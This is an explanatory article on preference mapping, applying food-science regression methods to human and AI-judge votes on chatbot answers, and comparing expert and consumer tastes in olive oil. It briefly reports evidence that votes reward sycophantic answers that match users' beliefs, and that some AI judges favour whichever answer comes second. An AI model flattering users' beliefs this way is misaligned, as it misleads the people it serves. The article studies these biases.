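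The table also includes a second group of the same size with mirror-image tastes. Its curve is 6.5 − x − 0.5x², with a peak at −1. Averaging the two groups cancels the x terms and leaves 6.5 − 0.5x², which peaks at 0, where neither group has its ideal. A straight line fitted to the averages is even more misleading, because it is flat, making it seem that detail doesn't matter to anyone.

The compromise does little harm in this case because both groups rate it 6.5, only half a point below their favourites. But if their ideals were at −3 and 3, with curves of the same height and width, the average would still have a single peak at 0. The best answer on average would then be one that both groups disliked, rating it just 2.5.

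### Finding the segments

To avoid averaging away such differences, analysts usually group people whose ratings follow similar patterns across all the products before they draw the map. *Multiblock modeling for complex preference study* (Bougeard and Cardinal, 2014) used ratings of 30 smoked salmons by 1,063 European consumers, whom earlier researchers had sorted into six segments of 37 to 404 people.

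Clustering software will find clusters in almost any data. *Incorporation of Citrus Peel-Derived Bioactive Compounds into a Fish-Based Food Product* reports a map of fish pastes with seven clusters from a panel of 24 tasters, far below ISO's minimum of 60. That is an average of three to four people per cluster, so one person's unusual ratings could move a whole cluster a long way on the map.

The results also depend on the clustering method and the software. Yenket analysed consumer data on milk and fragrances with several clustering methods and found that most of them didn't group people well by the products they liked. Sorting people by hand, according to their best-liked and least-liked products, gave more uniform groups. Different programs produced different maps of the same data, even with the same mapping method. Yenket advises checking any conclusion against the original attribute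 scores, because an external map alone may not be enough to support recommendations when the data are complicated.

### The same regression for pairwise votes

AI developers mostly have votes between two answers, with no liking rating to put on the left side of Carroll's equation. The Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the gap between two answers' scores, offers a way around this. Suppose each score is a weighted sum of attributes:

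r = a0 + a1 x1 + a2 x2

Subtracting B's score from A's removes a0, since it is the same for both:

log odds of choosing A = a1 (x1_A − x1_B) + a2 (x2_A − x2_B)

This is a logistic regression of the choice on the attribute differences. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, credits the idea to a 1973 paper by Springall. The coefficients are the attribute weights. If a1 is 0.5 and x1 is detail, an answer that is one step more detailed and otherwise equal wins 62% of the time.

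The regression has no intercept. Adding one would mean that A has an advantage even when the answers have identical attributes, which makes sense only if A's place in the comparison matters. Cattelan's example is a sports team playing at home. For chatbot votes, the equivalent could be the answer on the left of the screen.

So far this is the vector model, in which more detail always helps or always hurts. An ideal point needs a squared term in each score, so that r = a x + b x². The log odds become:

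a (x_A − x_B) + b (x_A² − x_B²)

The new term has to be the difference between the squares. The square of the difference stays the same when A and B swap places, so it can't favour either one.

The first group's curve has a = 1 and b = −0.5. If we assume for simplicity that one point of liking equals one unit of log odds, an answer with detail 1 beats one with detail 0 in 62% of votes. The more detailed answer wins only 38% of votes when detail 2 is compared with 1, and 18% when 3 is compared with 2. Each pair differs by one step, so a regression on simple differences would predict the same percentage for all three. The peak is still at −a / (2b), or 1, and a different conversion between liking and log odds would not move it, because a and b would be multiplied by the same number.

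The votes also have to cover enough of the scale. The difference between the squares equals (x_A − x_B) × (x_A + x_B). If the two detail scores add up to about the same number in every pair, the squared term is nearly a multiple of the simple difference, and more votes on similar pairs will do little to separate them. Cattelan warns that more flexible curves may need large datasets, but notes that nobody had studied how large.

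Facts about the voter, such as age, cancel in the same way as a0 because they are the same for both answers. They can enter the model only in combination with an attribute, for example if older users have a stronger preference for detail. In Cattelan's example, 303 students in Vienna compared six foreign universities in pairs. Students who spoke good French were more inclined towards Paris, and those who spoke Italian towards Milan. For a management student who spoke English and French, the model gave London a 46% chance of being preferred to Paris and Paris a 41% chance of being preferred to London, with a 13% chance of no preference. For a student with the same languages and another main subject, the figures were 55% for London and 33% for Paris.

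A developer who doesn't know which facts about voters matter can try to infer segments from the votes. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) presents a reward model in which a person's choice depends on which answer is closer to their ideal point. Each ideal point is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes. If two prototypes sit at −1 and 1 on the detail scale, respective weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give an ideal point of 0.5. For a new user, the model only has to estimate the weights, which takes far fewer votes than starting from scratch.

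Chen and colleagues tested this on pairs of AI-generated images, adding colour filters to create two artificial groups of users with different colour preferences. Their model predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model with one set of preferences. But in simulations with too few votes per person, allowing for several groups could make predictions worse. On real votes about summaries, five prototypes did hardly better than one (59.7% against 59.3%), though rigid instructions may have hidden differences between annotators.

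PAL places answers using a language model's internal representation, which it reshapes to fit the votes, so its axes have no names and it is not quite an external map. It might find two groups with ideals far apart without showing that they disagree about how detailed answers should be. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes another option, distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. A wide range is a sign to the developer that something unrecorded affects the votes. Neither method identifies the attribute, so somebody has to measure attributes separately.

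### Attributes that nobody measured

An external map can explain liking only through the attributes in the panel's table. If an important attribute is missing, its effect may be attributed to the others. Suppose each extra step of length lowers liking by 0.5, each extra step of useful facts raises it by 1, and answers one step longer contain, on average, 0.8 steps more facts. A regression that includes only length will estimate its effect as −0.5 + 0.8, or 0.3. The developer would conclude that users like long answers, when they dislike length but accept it for the facts.

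Bougeard and Cardinal tested the effect of adding more measurements to the table. The standard map of smoked salmon used 25 sensory attributes, while their own method used 44 measurements, including chemical and microbiological ones, arranged in five blocks. They repeatedly left out a third of the salmons and predicted how much each segment would like them. Of the three models they compared, the standard map best fitted the salmons used to build it but was worst at predicting liking for those left out. The new method was best at predicting it. A good fit is therefore poor evidence that a map includes the right attributes.

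This problem is probably worse for AI answers. A food company can add salt to a soup without changing the rest of the recipe, but when a developer asks a model to lengthen an answer without adding facts, the tone or structure may change too. There are also more attributes that might matter, and they depend on the question, since a scale for whether code works is irrelevant when the user asked for a poem.

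### Whether users and panelists perceive the same things

The map also assumes that consumers perceive the products roughly as the panel describes them. Jaeger and colleagues (2000), in *Behavioural extensions to preference mapping*, argue that the evidence is against this. Their data on apples suggested that consumers rely on a few key attributes, whereas a panel's map combines many. If a component mixes one attribute that people notice with ten that they don't, the regression can reduce the whole component's weight, but it can't pick out the attribute that matters. Jaeger and colleagues suggest weighting each attribute to reflect how consumers see the products.

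The evidence on whether experts and consumers agree is mixed. Sánchez and colleagues cite a comparison of 12 perfumes in which the expert and consumer panels' descriptions didn't differ significantly. Agreement seems to depend on the products and attributes.

The assumption that lay users perceive what experts rate is safer for length and formality than for accuracy. If lay users can't see the errors that experts mark, accuracy will get a weight near zero, however much those users care about the truth. A developer could add a column for how accurate each answer seems, scored by lay users who don't take part in the liking test. If seeming accuracy has a large weight and actual accuracy has almost none, lay users are favoring answers that sound right, whether or not they are.

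### Many answers, few shared ratings

Food researchers struggle to include enough products because consumers can taste only about 8 to 12 before they tire. AI developers can generate hundreds of answers to one question at almost no cost, but they rarely ask many people to rate the same answers.

The standard method requires every consumer to rate every product, but people in preference datasets usually cast too few votes to fit a separate curve for each person. With HelpSteer's five attributes, the full quadratic model has 21 coefficients, or 20 for pairwise votes, while most participants in SEAL Showdown voted three times or fewer. The developer can pool everyone's votes into one regression, but then the mirror-image preferences of the groups in the example cancel out again.

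Varying prompts create another difficulty, which food testers avoid because everyone in a soup test eats the same soups. A detail score of 2 may be ideal for a question about a contract and absurd for a question about the time in Tokyo. Pairwise regression removes part of the problem because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so anything that affects liking for both equally, such as a dull topic, cancels out. A change in the ideal point doesn't cancel out. If users want detail 1 for half of the prompts and −1 for the other half, the pooled ratings will peak at 0, as they did with two groups of users. Differences between users call for personalised answers, but here the model should instead match the level of detail to the question.

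One solution is to let the ideal point depend on the prompt, as one version of PAL does. Another, closer to a food test, is to treat 10 versions of a chatbot as the products, describe each by its average attributes over many prompts, and have 100 people use all 10. This would satisfy the standard method, but it could only show how much detail people like on the whole. A third is to write 10 answers to one common prompt, varying in detail and warmth, and ask a few hundred users to rate them all. This would give a proper map for that prompt, but the developer would need to repeat it for other prompts to learn how far the result carries over.

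### Beyond the tested range

A preference map is most reliable in the region between the products people have tried, but the ideal product sometimes falls outside it. *Construction of an Ideal Map (IdMap) based on the ideal profiles* compared quadratic preference maps with maps of the ideal products that consumers described. The ideal perfume fell among the perfumes tested, while the ideal croissant fell outside the range of those tested. In the second case, a bakery can bake the suggested croissant and serve it to people before changing its recipe.

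Training a chatbot on a reward model tends to push it towards answers unlike those in the data, usually without people judging the new answers along the way. Because a reward model is a neural network, it can learn that liking rises to a peak and then falls, but only if the votes include answers from both sides of the peak.

Suppose the developer in the worked example had tested only the three least detailed answers. A straight line through their ratings has a slope of 2 and an R² of 0.98, which looks excellent, but at x = 3 it predicts a liking of 12.7 on a scale that ends at 9. Food researchers can catch this kind of error with mapping software, documented in Rebhi and Malouche's *PrefMap*, that counts how many predictions fall outside the liking scale at each point on the map. Scores based on pairwise votes have no upper limit, so an impossible prediction looks the same as a prediction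 for a very good answer.

The curve isn't safe to extrapolate either. Its prediction of 5 at x = 3 assumes that the decline in liking keeps accelerating at the same rate, and the example has no ratings to check that against. The developer could check by pausing the training, collecting ratings of the chatbot's more detailed new answers, and refitting the model.

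## Preference maps fitted to AI feedback

Several groups of AI researchers have run the mapping regression on people's votes and ratings for chatbot answers, under names such as style control, policy capturing and discrete choice. Most measured the attributes with a program that counted features of the text or an AI model that scored them, and none used a trained panel.

### Attributes a program can count

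Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) ranks models by users' votes, using a Bradley–Terry formula with extra terms for style:

log odds of choosing A = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + c1 × (length difference) + c2 × (formatting difference) + c3 × (loading time difference)

A program measures length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and formatting by the number of headings, lists and similar elements. A food company estimates such coefficients to learn how to change a recipe, whereas Scale AI uses them to remove the effect of style from the ranking, a method called style control. In the raw votes, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

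Style control can subtract too much. The formula has no term for useful facts, so if longer answers contain more of them, models lose credit for supplying them. Controlling for loading time can cause the same problem. Users favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with careful thought, although Scale AI acknowledges that something unmeasured could explain the pattern. Controlling for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering from second place to seventh. If the reasoning improved its answers, the control removed part of that improvement from its score.

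Length also mattered most in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a reanalysis of the public dataset PRISM. In late 2023, PRISM's participants rated how important various qualities of AI answers were to them, then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The reanalysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models. It compares each answer only with other answers the same person received to the same message, so generous raters and dull topics can't affect the result.

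Programs computed 12 features of each answer. Holding the other features, the model and the screen position constant, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Scores were 3.69 points higher for the same increase in similarity between the answer and the prompt, and 1.93 points higher for the same increase in lists and headings. Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers lowered scores by 2.14 points, while phrases expressing caution made almost no difference. Model and position alone explained about 20% of the variation, and adding the 12 features raised this to 26%.

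The median answer in PRISM was only 57 words long, and the regression can't show an ideal length because it uses the logarithm of length. The result therefore doesn't mean that chatbots should write as much as possible.

### Attributes an AI model scores

A program can't count truthfulness or empathy, so researchers have used AI models to score them. In an early example, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, less assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. The paper then used these features to predict which answer human annotators had preferred.

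Using only a short list of named attributes, the regression predicted 71.3% of the votes it hadn't been fitted to. A reward model with 52 billion parameters predicted roughly 72%, but nobody could explain its predictions. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of winning, which is evidence that the votes favored sycophantic answers. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points.

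Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed 128,317 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They used 13 style features and a factual accuracy score from 0 to 10, which the AI model GLM 5.2 assigned to every answer. Accuracy was the attribute users valued most, though its importance varied widely between users and prompts.

But the result depends on what GLM 5.2's scores measured. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore a sample, and the two models put an estimated 81% of answers in the same band (low, middle or high). Agreement between two AI models doesn't show that a domain expert would find the same errors. If GLM 5.2 sometimes gave high scores to answers that merely sounded right, part of the weight on accuracy is a weight on plausibility. The choice model also assumes that, other things equal, users never prefer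 a less accurate answer, so it could show that some users ignore accuracy but not that they dislike it.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AI models for both the overall preferences and the attribute comparisons in their regression. They had 21 AI judges choose between the answers in 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets, and also compare the answers on 87 attributes, from verbosity to empathy. Each attribute had its own request, so a judge comparing two answers for humour couldn't see what it had said about their clarity. This should limit the halo effect, although a judge could still form the same general impression each time. The researchers repeated each attribute request with the answers in the opposite order, for a total of 182.7 million requests.

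When judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, a pattern Cao and colleagues call "hidden consensus". This figure excludes two small models that picked whichever answer came second about 80% of the time. In one pair of answers about home workouts, 8 judges preferred A and 11 preferred B. All 19 found B more specific, and all 18 who judged insight consistently found A more insightful.

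The 85.9% agreement covers only the 22% of possible comparisons in which each judge named the same answer in both orders. With one reading instead of two, agreement fell to 69.5%, and across all pairs judges agreed no more often on attributes (76.5%) than on the overall winner (76.7%). Requiring consistent answers is reasonable, since a panel leader wouldn't trust a taster who can't repeat a score, but it limits the finding to differences clear enough for both AI judges to report twice.

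Agreement also depends heavily on the attribute:

| Attribute | Agreement across all pairs | Agreement when judges chose different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 96.5% | 96.2% |
| Level of detail | 95.5% | 94.2% |
| Completeness | 93.5% | 83.8% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 91.4% | 66.4% |
| Factual accuracy | 85.2% | 64.3% |

When two AI judges prefer different answers, they still almost always agree on which is longer, but they agree on which is more accurate only moderately more often than the 50% expected by chance. They may have preferred different answers because they disagreed about the facts, or a halo effect may have raised each judge's accuracy rating for the answer it preferred. Either way, AI judges are least dependable on accuracy, the attribute for which a developer would most want an expert.

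Cao and colleagues also ran a small human study, in which seven people agreed on 92.3% of attribute comparisons but only 62.1% of overall choices. The researchers selected all 23 answer pairs for their visible differences, and 21 of them also because AI judges disagreed about the winner, so the percentages don't apply to answers in general. Participants made their overall choice first. If that choice had influenced their attribute ratings, people who preferred different answers should also have disagreed about the attributes, but they agreed on 89.9% of attribute comparisons.

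In MultiPref, by contrast, attribute scores from other people predicted the wrong winner almost 30% of the time. This is probably partly because MultiPref's attributes, especially helpfulness, were broader than most of JudgeProfile's, and people can agree that one answer is more concise while disagreeing about whether it's better.

### Discovering attributes in the answers

A fixed list of attributes leaves out whatever the researchers didn't think of. Taste panels avoid this by deriving their attributes from the samples. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) automated a similar process in *What's in My Human Feedback?*

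The method converts each answer in a pair into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represents each such list using a few active features, then learns 32 recurring kinds of difference. About four are active in a typical pair.

Next, an AI model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". A second AI model gets only the description and uses it to label 300 other pairs. If its labels don't match the feature better than chance, the researchers discard the feature. This resembles the test in which panelists have to identify reference standards from coded samples, although here the feature is measured before it is named. Finally, the researchers fit a logistic regression of people's votes on the remaining features,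 holding the difference in length constant.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. The features predicted votes with an average score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a conventional reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The features also matched annotators' stated reasons fairly well. In one dataset, 60.4% of written explanations matched at least one feature active for that pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

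On Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, more than any other feature. The researchers read the strongest examples and found that the refusals were appropriate and the winning answers often contained unsafe material. They reversed up to 1,000 of these votes and trained a small reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no clear loss on other tests.

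A feature's name can mislead, however. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to cover a wide range of values, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. In the examples, sustainability seemed to have nothing to do with what the user had asked. The annotators probably weren't hostile to the environment, since 75% placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these votes might learn to mark down sustainability even where it is relevant.

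The method can also find preferences only for features that differ between the answers in a pair. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment used one model told to give answers with diverse values, so its pairs differed more in topic. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness, so the resulting map has no axis for accuracy, however much users care about it.

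### Different people, different weights

The same attribute can make answers more popular in one dataset and less popular in another. Movva and colleagues found this for flippant jokes, which people favored on Reddit and Arena but paid annotators disfavored in an Anthropic dataset. In JudgeProfile, picking the more verbose answer matched 79% of the labels in one dataset and 27% in another. Some of this variation comes from different tastes, and some from how researchers produced each dataset's answer pairs.

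AI judges also weight attributes differently. Cao and colleagues regressed each judge's overall choices on its attribute readings. Each judge's weights were similar across two halves of the data, but the weights differed between judges. One version of Google's Gemma model gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another gave more weight to empathy. When two judges agreed on every attribute that both had read consistently, with at least 20 such attributes in each case, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

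A developer may be able to keep a judge's attribute readings and change only the weights. Cao and colleagues did this by fitting 87 new weights to the labels in each dataset. Average agreement with labels held back for testing rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labelled pairs per dataset, the new weights did better than fine-tuning (further training of the judge itself) for all four judges tested. With all the labels, fine-tuning did better for three of the four, perhaps because a fixed set of weights can't represent attributes that matter only in combination or only for some prompts.

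Of the methods in these studies, reweighting comes closest to external preference mapping, because one source supplies the attributes and another the preferences. But not all the preferences come from lay users. People labeled nine of the 17 datasets, AI models labeled two, and the other six came from benchmarks with their own criteria.

*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) looked for segments among human readers. It combined five datasets, which together covered 101 readers and 1,471 stories by people and AI models. Software measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how much the emotional tone changed. The researchers then trained a separate model for each reader to predict that reader's preferences, and grouped readers by which features mattered most in their models.

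Readers fell into two groups, though the grouping used no information about their backgrounds. Most lay readers were in the group to whom sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered most. Most critics and professional writers were in the group to whom the range of themes, rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone mattered more. Literature students were split between the two.

Expertise is a plausible explanation, but the lay readers and the experts also read different stories. A feature can't seem important to a reader if it hardly varies among the stories they read, so the groups may partly reflect the datasets. Of the 78 lay readers, 68 were business students judging the same set of film synopses. The split among the literature students is better evidence of a real difference between readers, since they all judged stories from one dataset. The "preferences" that Marco and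 colleagues modeled were sums of each reader's scores for qualities such as creativity and readability, not overall preferences, so any halo effect in those scores is part of what the models explain.

### How much a person's own weights help

If people weight attributes differently, a chatbot should be able to please them more by learning each person's weights. The evidence for large gains comes from a simulation. Fradkin and colleagues used their model of Arena votes to simulate a system that generates answers from ten models and shows each user the best one for them. If the system used both the prompt and the user's tastes to choose, it would beat the single best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65% of the time, compared with 54% if it used only the prompt.

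Personal information has barely improved predictions of real ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu predicted which of two answers a PRISM participant would rate higher. A single model for all participants was right for 65.8% of pairs. Adding the most useful personal information, such as complaints the person had made in other conversations, raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Replacing the shared model with a more flexible one, still without personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

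The two results are less contradictory than they look. The 65% is a prediction from a fitted model that assumes the system knows each user's tastes exactly, and nobody voted on the answers the system chose. When Fradkin and colleagues simulated learning those tastes from 40 votes, the system got 58% of the extra benefit of knowing the user. When it also had to pick a model before seeing any answers, it won only 53% of the time. PRISM contains far less data to learn from, with a median of six conversations per person.

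Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that people differ in how much they favor longer answers. The effect of length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If those effects follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things equal. But when the researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of that person's conversations, the correlation between the two estimates averaged 0.02 across the 12 features and was at most about 0.05. The differences between people were stable, but there was too little data to identify the people who prefer shorter answers.

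Asking people directly may help if the question is concrete. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations later rewarded length less. The relative importance they assigned to broad qualities such as factuality and creativity didn't predict this. Another option is to personalise a single attribute. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of annotators, unlike the majority, preferred paragraphs to bullet points. Learning only this preference from 16 of a person's conversations improved predictions by up to 1.1%, without also tailoring answers to the person's politics.

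### Reward models with attribute weights or ideal points

The studies so far fit a map to votes after the fact. A developer can also build one into the reward model, so that training depends on named attributes. An influential example from 2024 is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained to predict 19 separate scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The ratings came from eight datasets. A second, smaller network reads the prompt and decides how much each score should count:

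R = Σ w_i × (s_i − λ_i × verbosity)

Here s_i is the score for attribute i, and w_i is its weight for this prompt. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The developers set each λ_i so that the corrected score has no correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. They trained the weighting network on pairwise votes using the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving the part that predicts the attributes unchanged.

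Suppose that after the length correction, answer A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, while B scores 0.5 and 0.9. For a maths question, the network might give helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1, so A wins by 0.75 to 0.54. For a question about mixing household chemicals, the weights might be 0.3 and 0.7, so B wins by 0.78 to 0.45. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, ArmoRM scored 89.0, while the conventional reward model it was built on scored 83.6.

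In Carroll's terms, ArmoRM is a vector model whose arrow changes direction with the prompt but not with the user. Since the weights can't be negative, a higher corrected score on any attribute never lowers the total. That suits correctness but not formality, which an answer can have too much of. The length correction also removes credit for anything that tends to accompany length, including useful detail.

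PAL, also from 2024, gives each user an ideal point, so it can represent both differences between users and too much of a good thing. A later version of it loses the second advantage. *SynthesizeMe!*, in full *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), reimplemented PAL for comparison but replaced the distance between the answer and the ideal point with a dot product, which multiplies their coordinates and adds up the results. Suppose a user's ideal level of detail is 1, and two answers have detail 1 and 3. By distance, the first is perfect and the second is two steps away. By dot product, the first scores 1 and the second scores 3, so the more detailed answer wins. The ideal point has become an arrow. (The two rules give the same ranking only if the coordinates of every answer form a vector of the same length.)

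More recent models have moved away from both designs. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) extracts features from inside the reward model and then uses GPT-4o to describe them, so nobody has to rate answers on 19 scales. One feature responds to calculations and programming, another to ethical considerations such as privacy. These are closer to topics than to attributes that a panel could score from low to high. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, kept the conventional design but gave the reward model four extra measurements of each answer: length, toxicity, whether it refuses, and how closely it matches the prompt. This raised the prediction score from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing.

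Among PAL's successors, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) builds each user's reward from a shared set of basic preferences, using a sample of that user's past choices. The Arena model from Fradkin and colleagues combines the main ideas of ArmoRM and PAL by letting its weights on named features vary with both the prompt and the user. But it is a vector model, so it has no ideal response length for a given user and prompt.

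It isn't clear that any of these models judge personalised answers well. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained on human ratings of such answers had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings, and strong AI judges did no better. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately. Part of the problem may be that they were judging on behalf of someone else, and the paper suggests that the user receiving the answer should ideally judge it.

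### What can replace a trained panel

A program counts words and headings more reliably than a sensory panel, but a panel measures what people perceive, which a text feature may miss. PRISM can be used to check directly whether text features match perception, because participants also rated the answer they had chosen in each conversation on seven attributes, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu had designed a text feature to match each one.

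Only two of the seven features, those for coherence and range of viewpoints, were clearly linked to the perception they were supposed to measure. The density of numbers and names, meant to capture how factual and informative an answer was, had almost no association with how factual people found it (0.01, in standard deviations). Length had a stronger association (0.09), although nobody had intended it as a measure of factuality. Phrases expressing caution were unrelated to perceived safety. A developer who labelled the density of numbers and names "factuality" and found that it had a small weight might wrongly conclude that users don't care about facts.

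The researchers tested whether people who said an attribute mattered to them gave higher ratings to answers that had more of it. The average effect was 0.00 points when attributes were measured with the text features, and 0.33 with a mixture of all 12 features weighted to predict perceptions. The effect was largest, at 0.85, when they used other participants' average impressions of the model that wrote the answer. This last measure is close to having one group of lay users describe the answers and another group say what they like.

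The impressions are still a rough substitute for a panel's scores. They describe a model's answers in general rather than the answer being rated, and participants gave them only for answers they had already chosen. Models that seemed strong on one attribute tended to seem strong on the others, with an average correlation of 0.92. After the researchers removed this general impression of quality, the effect fell to 0.29 but was still clearly above zero. Untrained users can therefore give some information about specific attributes, though much of what they report is overall quality.

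AI judges could probably take over much of a panel's work on visible attributes such as verbosity and detail, where they agree with one another even when their preferences differ. But they lack an equivalent of a panel's reference standards. In JudgeProfile, judges who chose different winners agreed 92.4% of the time about which answer had the higher hallucination rate (how much it made up), but only 64.3% of the time about which was more factually accurate. These attributes overlap so much that a panel leader would want to know why the figures differ before using either score. Agreement among AI judges could also come from shared errors, since many of them learned from similar text.

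A developer could test an AI judge the way a panel leader tests a recruit, by giving it several versions of an answer that differ in one known respect. If adding padding raises the judge's verbosity score but not its accuracy score, the judge can probably measure the two separately. If the padding also raises the accuracy score, the developer can't trust that score to estimate how much users value accuracy. A domain expert has to prepare the test versions for errors and omissions that only a specialist would recognise.

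## Where experts and consumers part over food and wine

A domain expert may notice a fault that an ordinary user misses. Both may also notice the same thing but value it differently, as food researchers found with olive oil.

### One set of oils, three groups of judges

Claudia Delgado and Jean-Xavier Guinard, sensory scientists at the University of California, Davis, studied 22 commercial olive oils labelled extra virgin, the top grade. Half came from California and half from abroad. A trained panel scored the oils on 22 attributes, 23 experts rated their quality, and 110 olive oil consumers from Northern California rated how much they liked each one.

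Delgado and Guinard used a method they call quality mapping to find out which attributes the experts rewarded. The external version is external preference mapping with the experts' quality scores in place of liking scores. The arrow on the map points towards the oils that experts rate highest, so an analyst can see what the experts value without relying on their explanations. The internal version starts from the experts' scores alone and shows whether the experts agree.

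The experts formed a single group. According to the summary in *Sensory analysis and consumer acceptance of 140 high-quality extra virgin olive oils* (Valli, Bendini and colleagues, 2013), they gave high ranks to oils that had no defects and were fruity, bitter and pungent (leaving a peppery sting in the throat). The consumers fell into three clusters. According to UC Davis' *Olive oil study shows some consumers like it rancid*, 74% of them did not like the oils that experts considered high-quality, and 44% liked oils with rancid flavours. Those shares add up to 118%, so at least 18% of the consumers must have done both.

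Both groups liked fruitiness. They differed over bitterness and pungency, which raised the experts' scores and lowered most consumers' liking. A separate panel had measured how bitter each oil was, so the researchers could use the same measurements to explain both sets of ratings.

### What the official grade requires

The experts' idea of quality is stricter than the official definition of extra virgin oil. Under the International Olive Council's *Method for the Organoleptic Assessment of Virgin Olive Oil* (2024), 8 to 12 trained tasters set aside their personal tastes and mark the strength of each attribute on a 10-centimetre line. A fixed rule then turns the panel's medians into a grade:

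| Grade | Median of the strongest defect | Median fruitiness |
|---|---|---|
| Extra virgin | 0.0 | Above 0.0 |
| Virgin | Above 0.0, up to 3.5 | Above 0.0 |

With eight tasters, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth highest scores. If three tasters detect rancidity and five don't, the median is zero and the oil can still be extra virgin. If the panel's scores for the deciding attribute vary too much, the leader has to repeat the test.

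The Council lists bitterness and pungency as positive attributes, and tasters measure them, but neither affects the grade. An oil with a median of 2.0 or less for both can be extra virgin, and its label may call it "mild". A consumer who prefers mild, fruity oil therefore disagrees with the experts in the Davis study but not with the official standard, while someone who enjoys rancid oil disagrees with both.

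The method also separates measurement from judgment. The tasters report how rancid an oil is, while the people who wrote the rule decided that rancidity should count against it.

### Familiarity and its rivals

Guinard attributes the liking for rancid oil to exposure. People learn to like the smells they are used to, and many of the imported oils that Californians buy are already rancid. UC Davis' *Imported olive oil quality unreliable, study finds* provides some evidence for the claim about imported oils, reporting that 66 of 90 samples from the five top-selling imported brands failed the international sensory standard for extra virgin oil.

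An international comparison also fits the explanation. *Consumer Perception, Attitudes, Liking and Preferences for Olive Oil* (Cicerale, Liem and Keast) describes a study in which 100 Spanish and 100 American consumers tasted five extra virgin olive oils and one refined olive oil. The Spanish group preferred intense oils with fruity, green and peppery notes, much as experts do. The Americans found those oils too bitter and pungent, and liked the bland refined oil. Olive oil was a daily food for 93% of the Spanish consumers and 8% of the Americans.

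Most Danes in another study found virgin olive oil tasty, while some of the British participants didn't. The average Dane also consumed more olive oil than the average Briton. Cicerale and colleagues put yearly consumption at 7,000 tons in Denmark and 61,000 in Britain, but Denmark has less than a tenth of Britain's population.

The dislike of bitterness is harder to explain by lack of exposure, because some consumers in olive-growing regions share it. Ben-Hassine found this in Tunisia in *Effect of processing technology on chemical, sensory, and consumers' hedonic rating*, and *Consumer Acceptance and Quality Parameters of the Commercial Olive Oils* found it in Galicia, in north-western Spain. Consumers in both places did, however, at least partly like pungency.

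| Group | Fruitiness | Pungency | Bitterness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the Davis study | Liked | Liked | Liked |
| Californian consumers | Liked | Mostly disliked | Mostly disliked |
| Spanish consumers in the comparison with Americans | Liked | Liked | Preferred oils that Americans found too bitter |
| Tunisian consumers | Liked | Partly liked | Disliked |
| Galician consumers | Not reported | Liked | Disliked |
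| Swiss fair visitors | Liked when ripe, not when green | Disliked | Disliked |

The last row comes from Valli and colleagues, who compared a trained panel's scores for 140 oils with ratings from visitors to a gourmet food fair in Zurich. None of the oils had defects such as rancidity. By the panel's scores, 63 of the oils (45%) fell in an "excellent" class, but only 27 (19.3%) had an average liking of at least 6 out of 9 among the visitors.

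That gap depends partly on where the researchers set the cutoffs, since more than half of the oils averaged between 5 and 6 for liking. Their preference map is better evidence. Liking rose with ripe fruit and sweetness and fell with bitterness and pungency. It was almost unrelated to "harmony", the panel's score for balance and complexity, which counted most in classing an oil as excellent.

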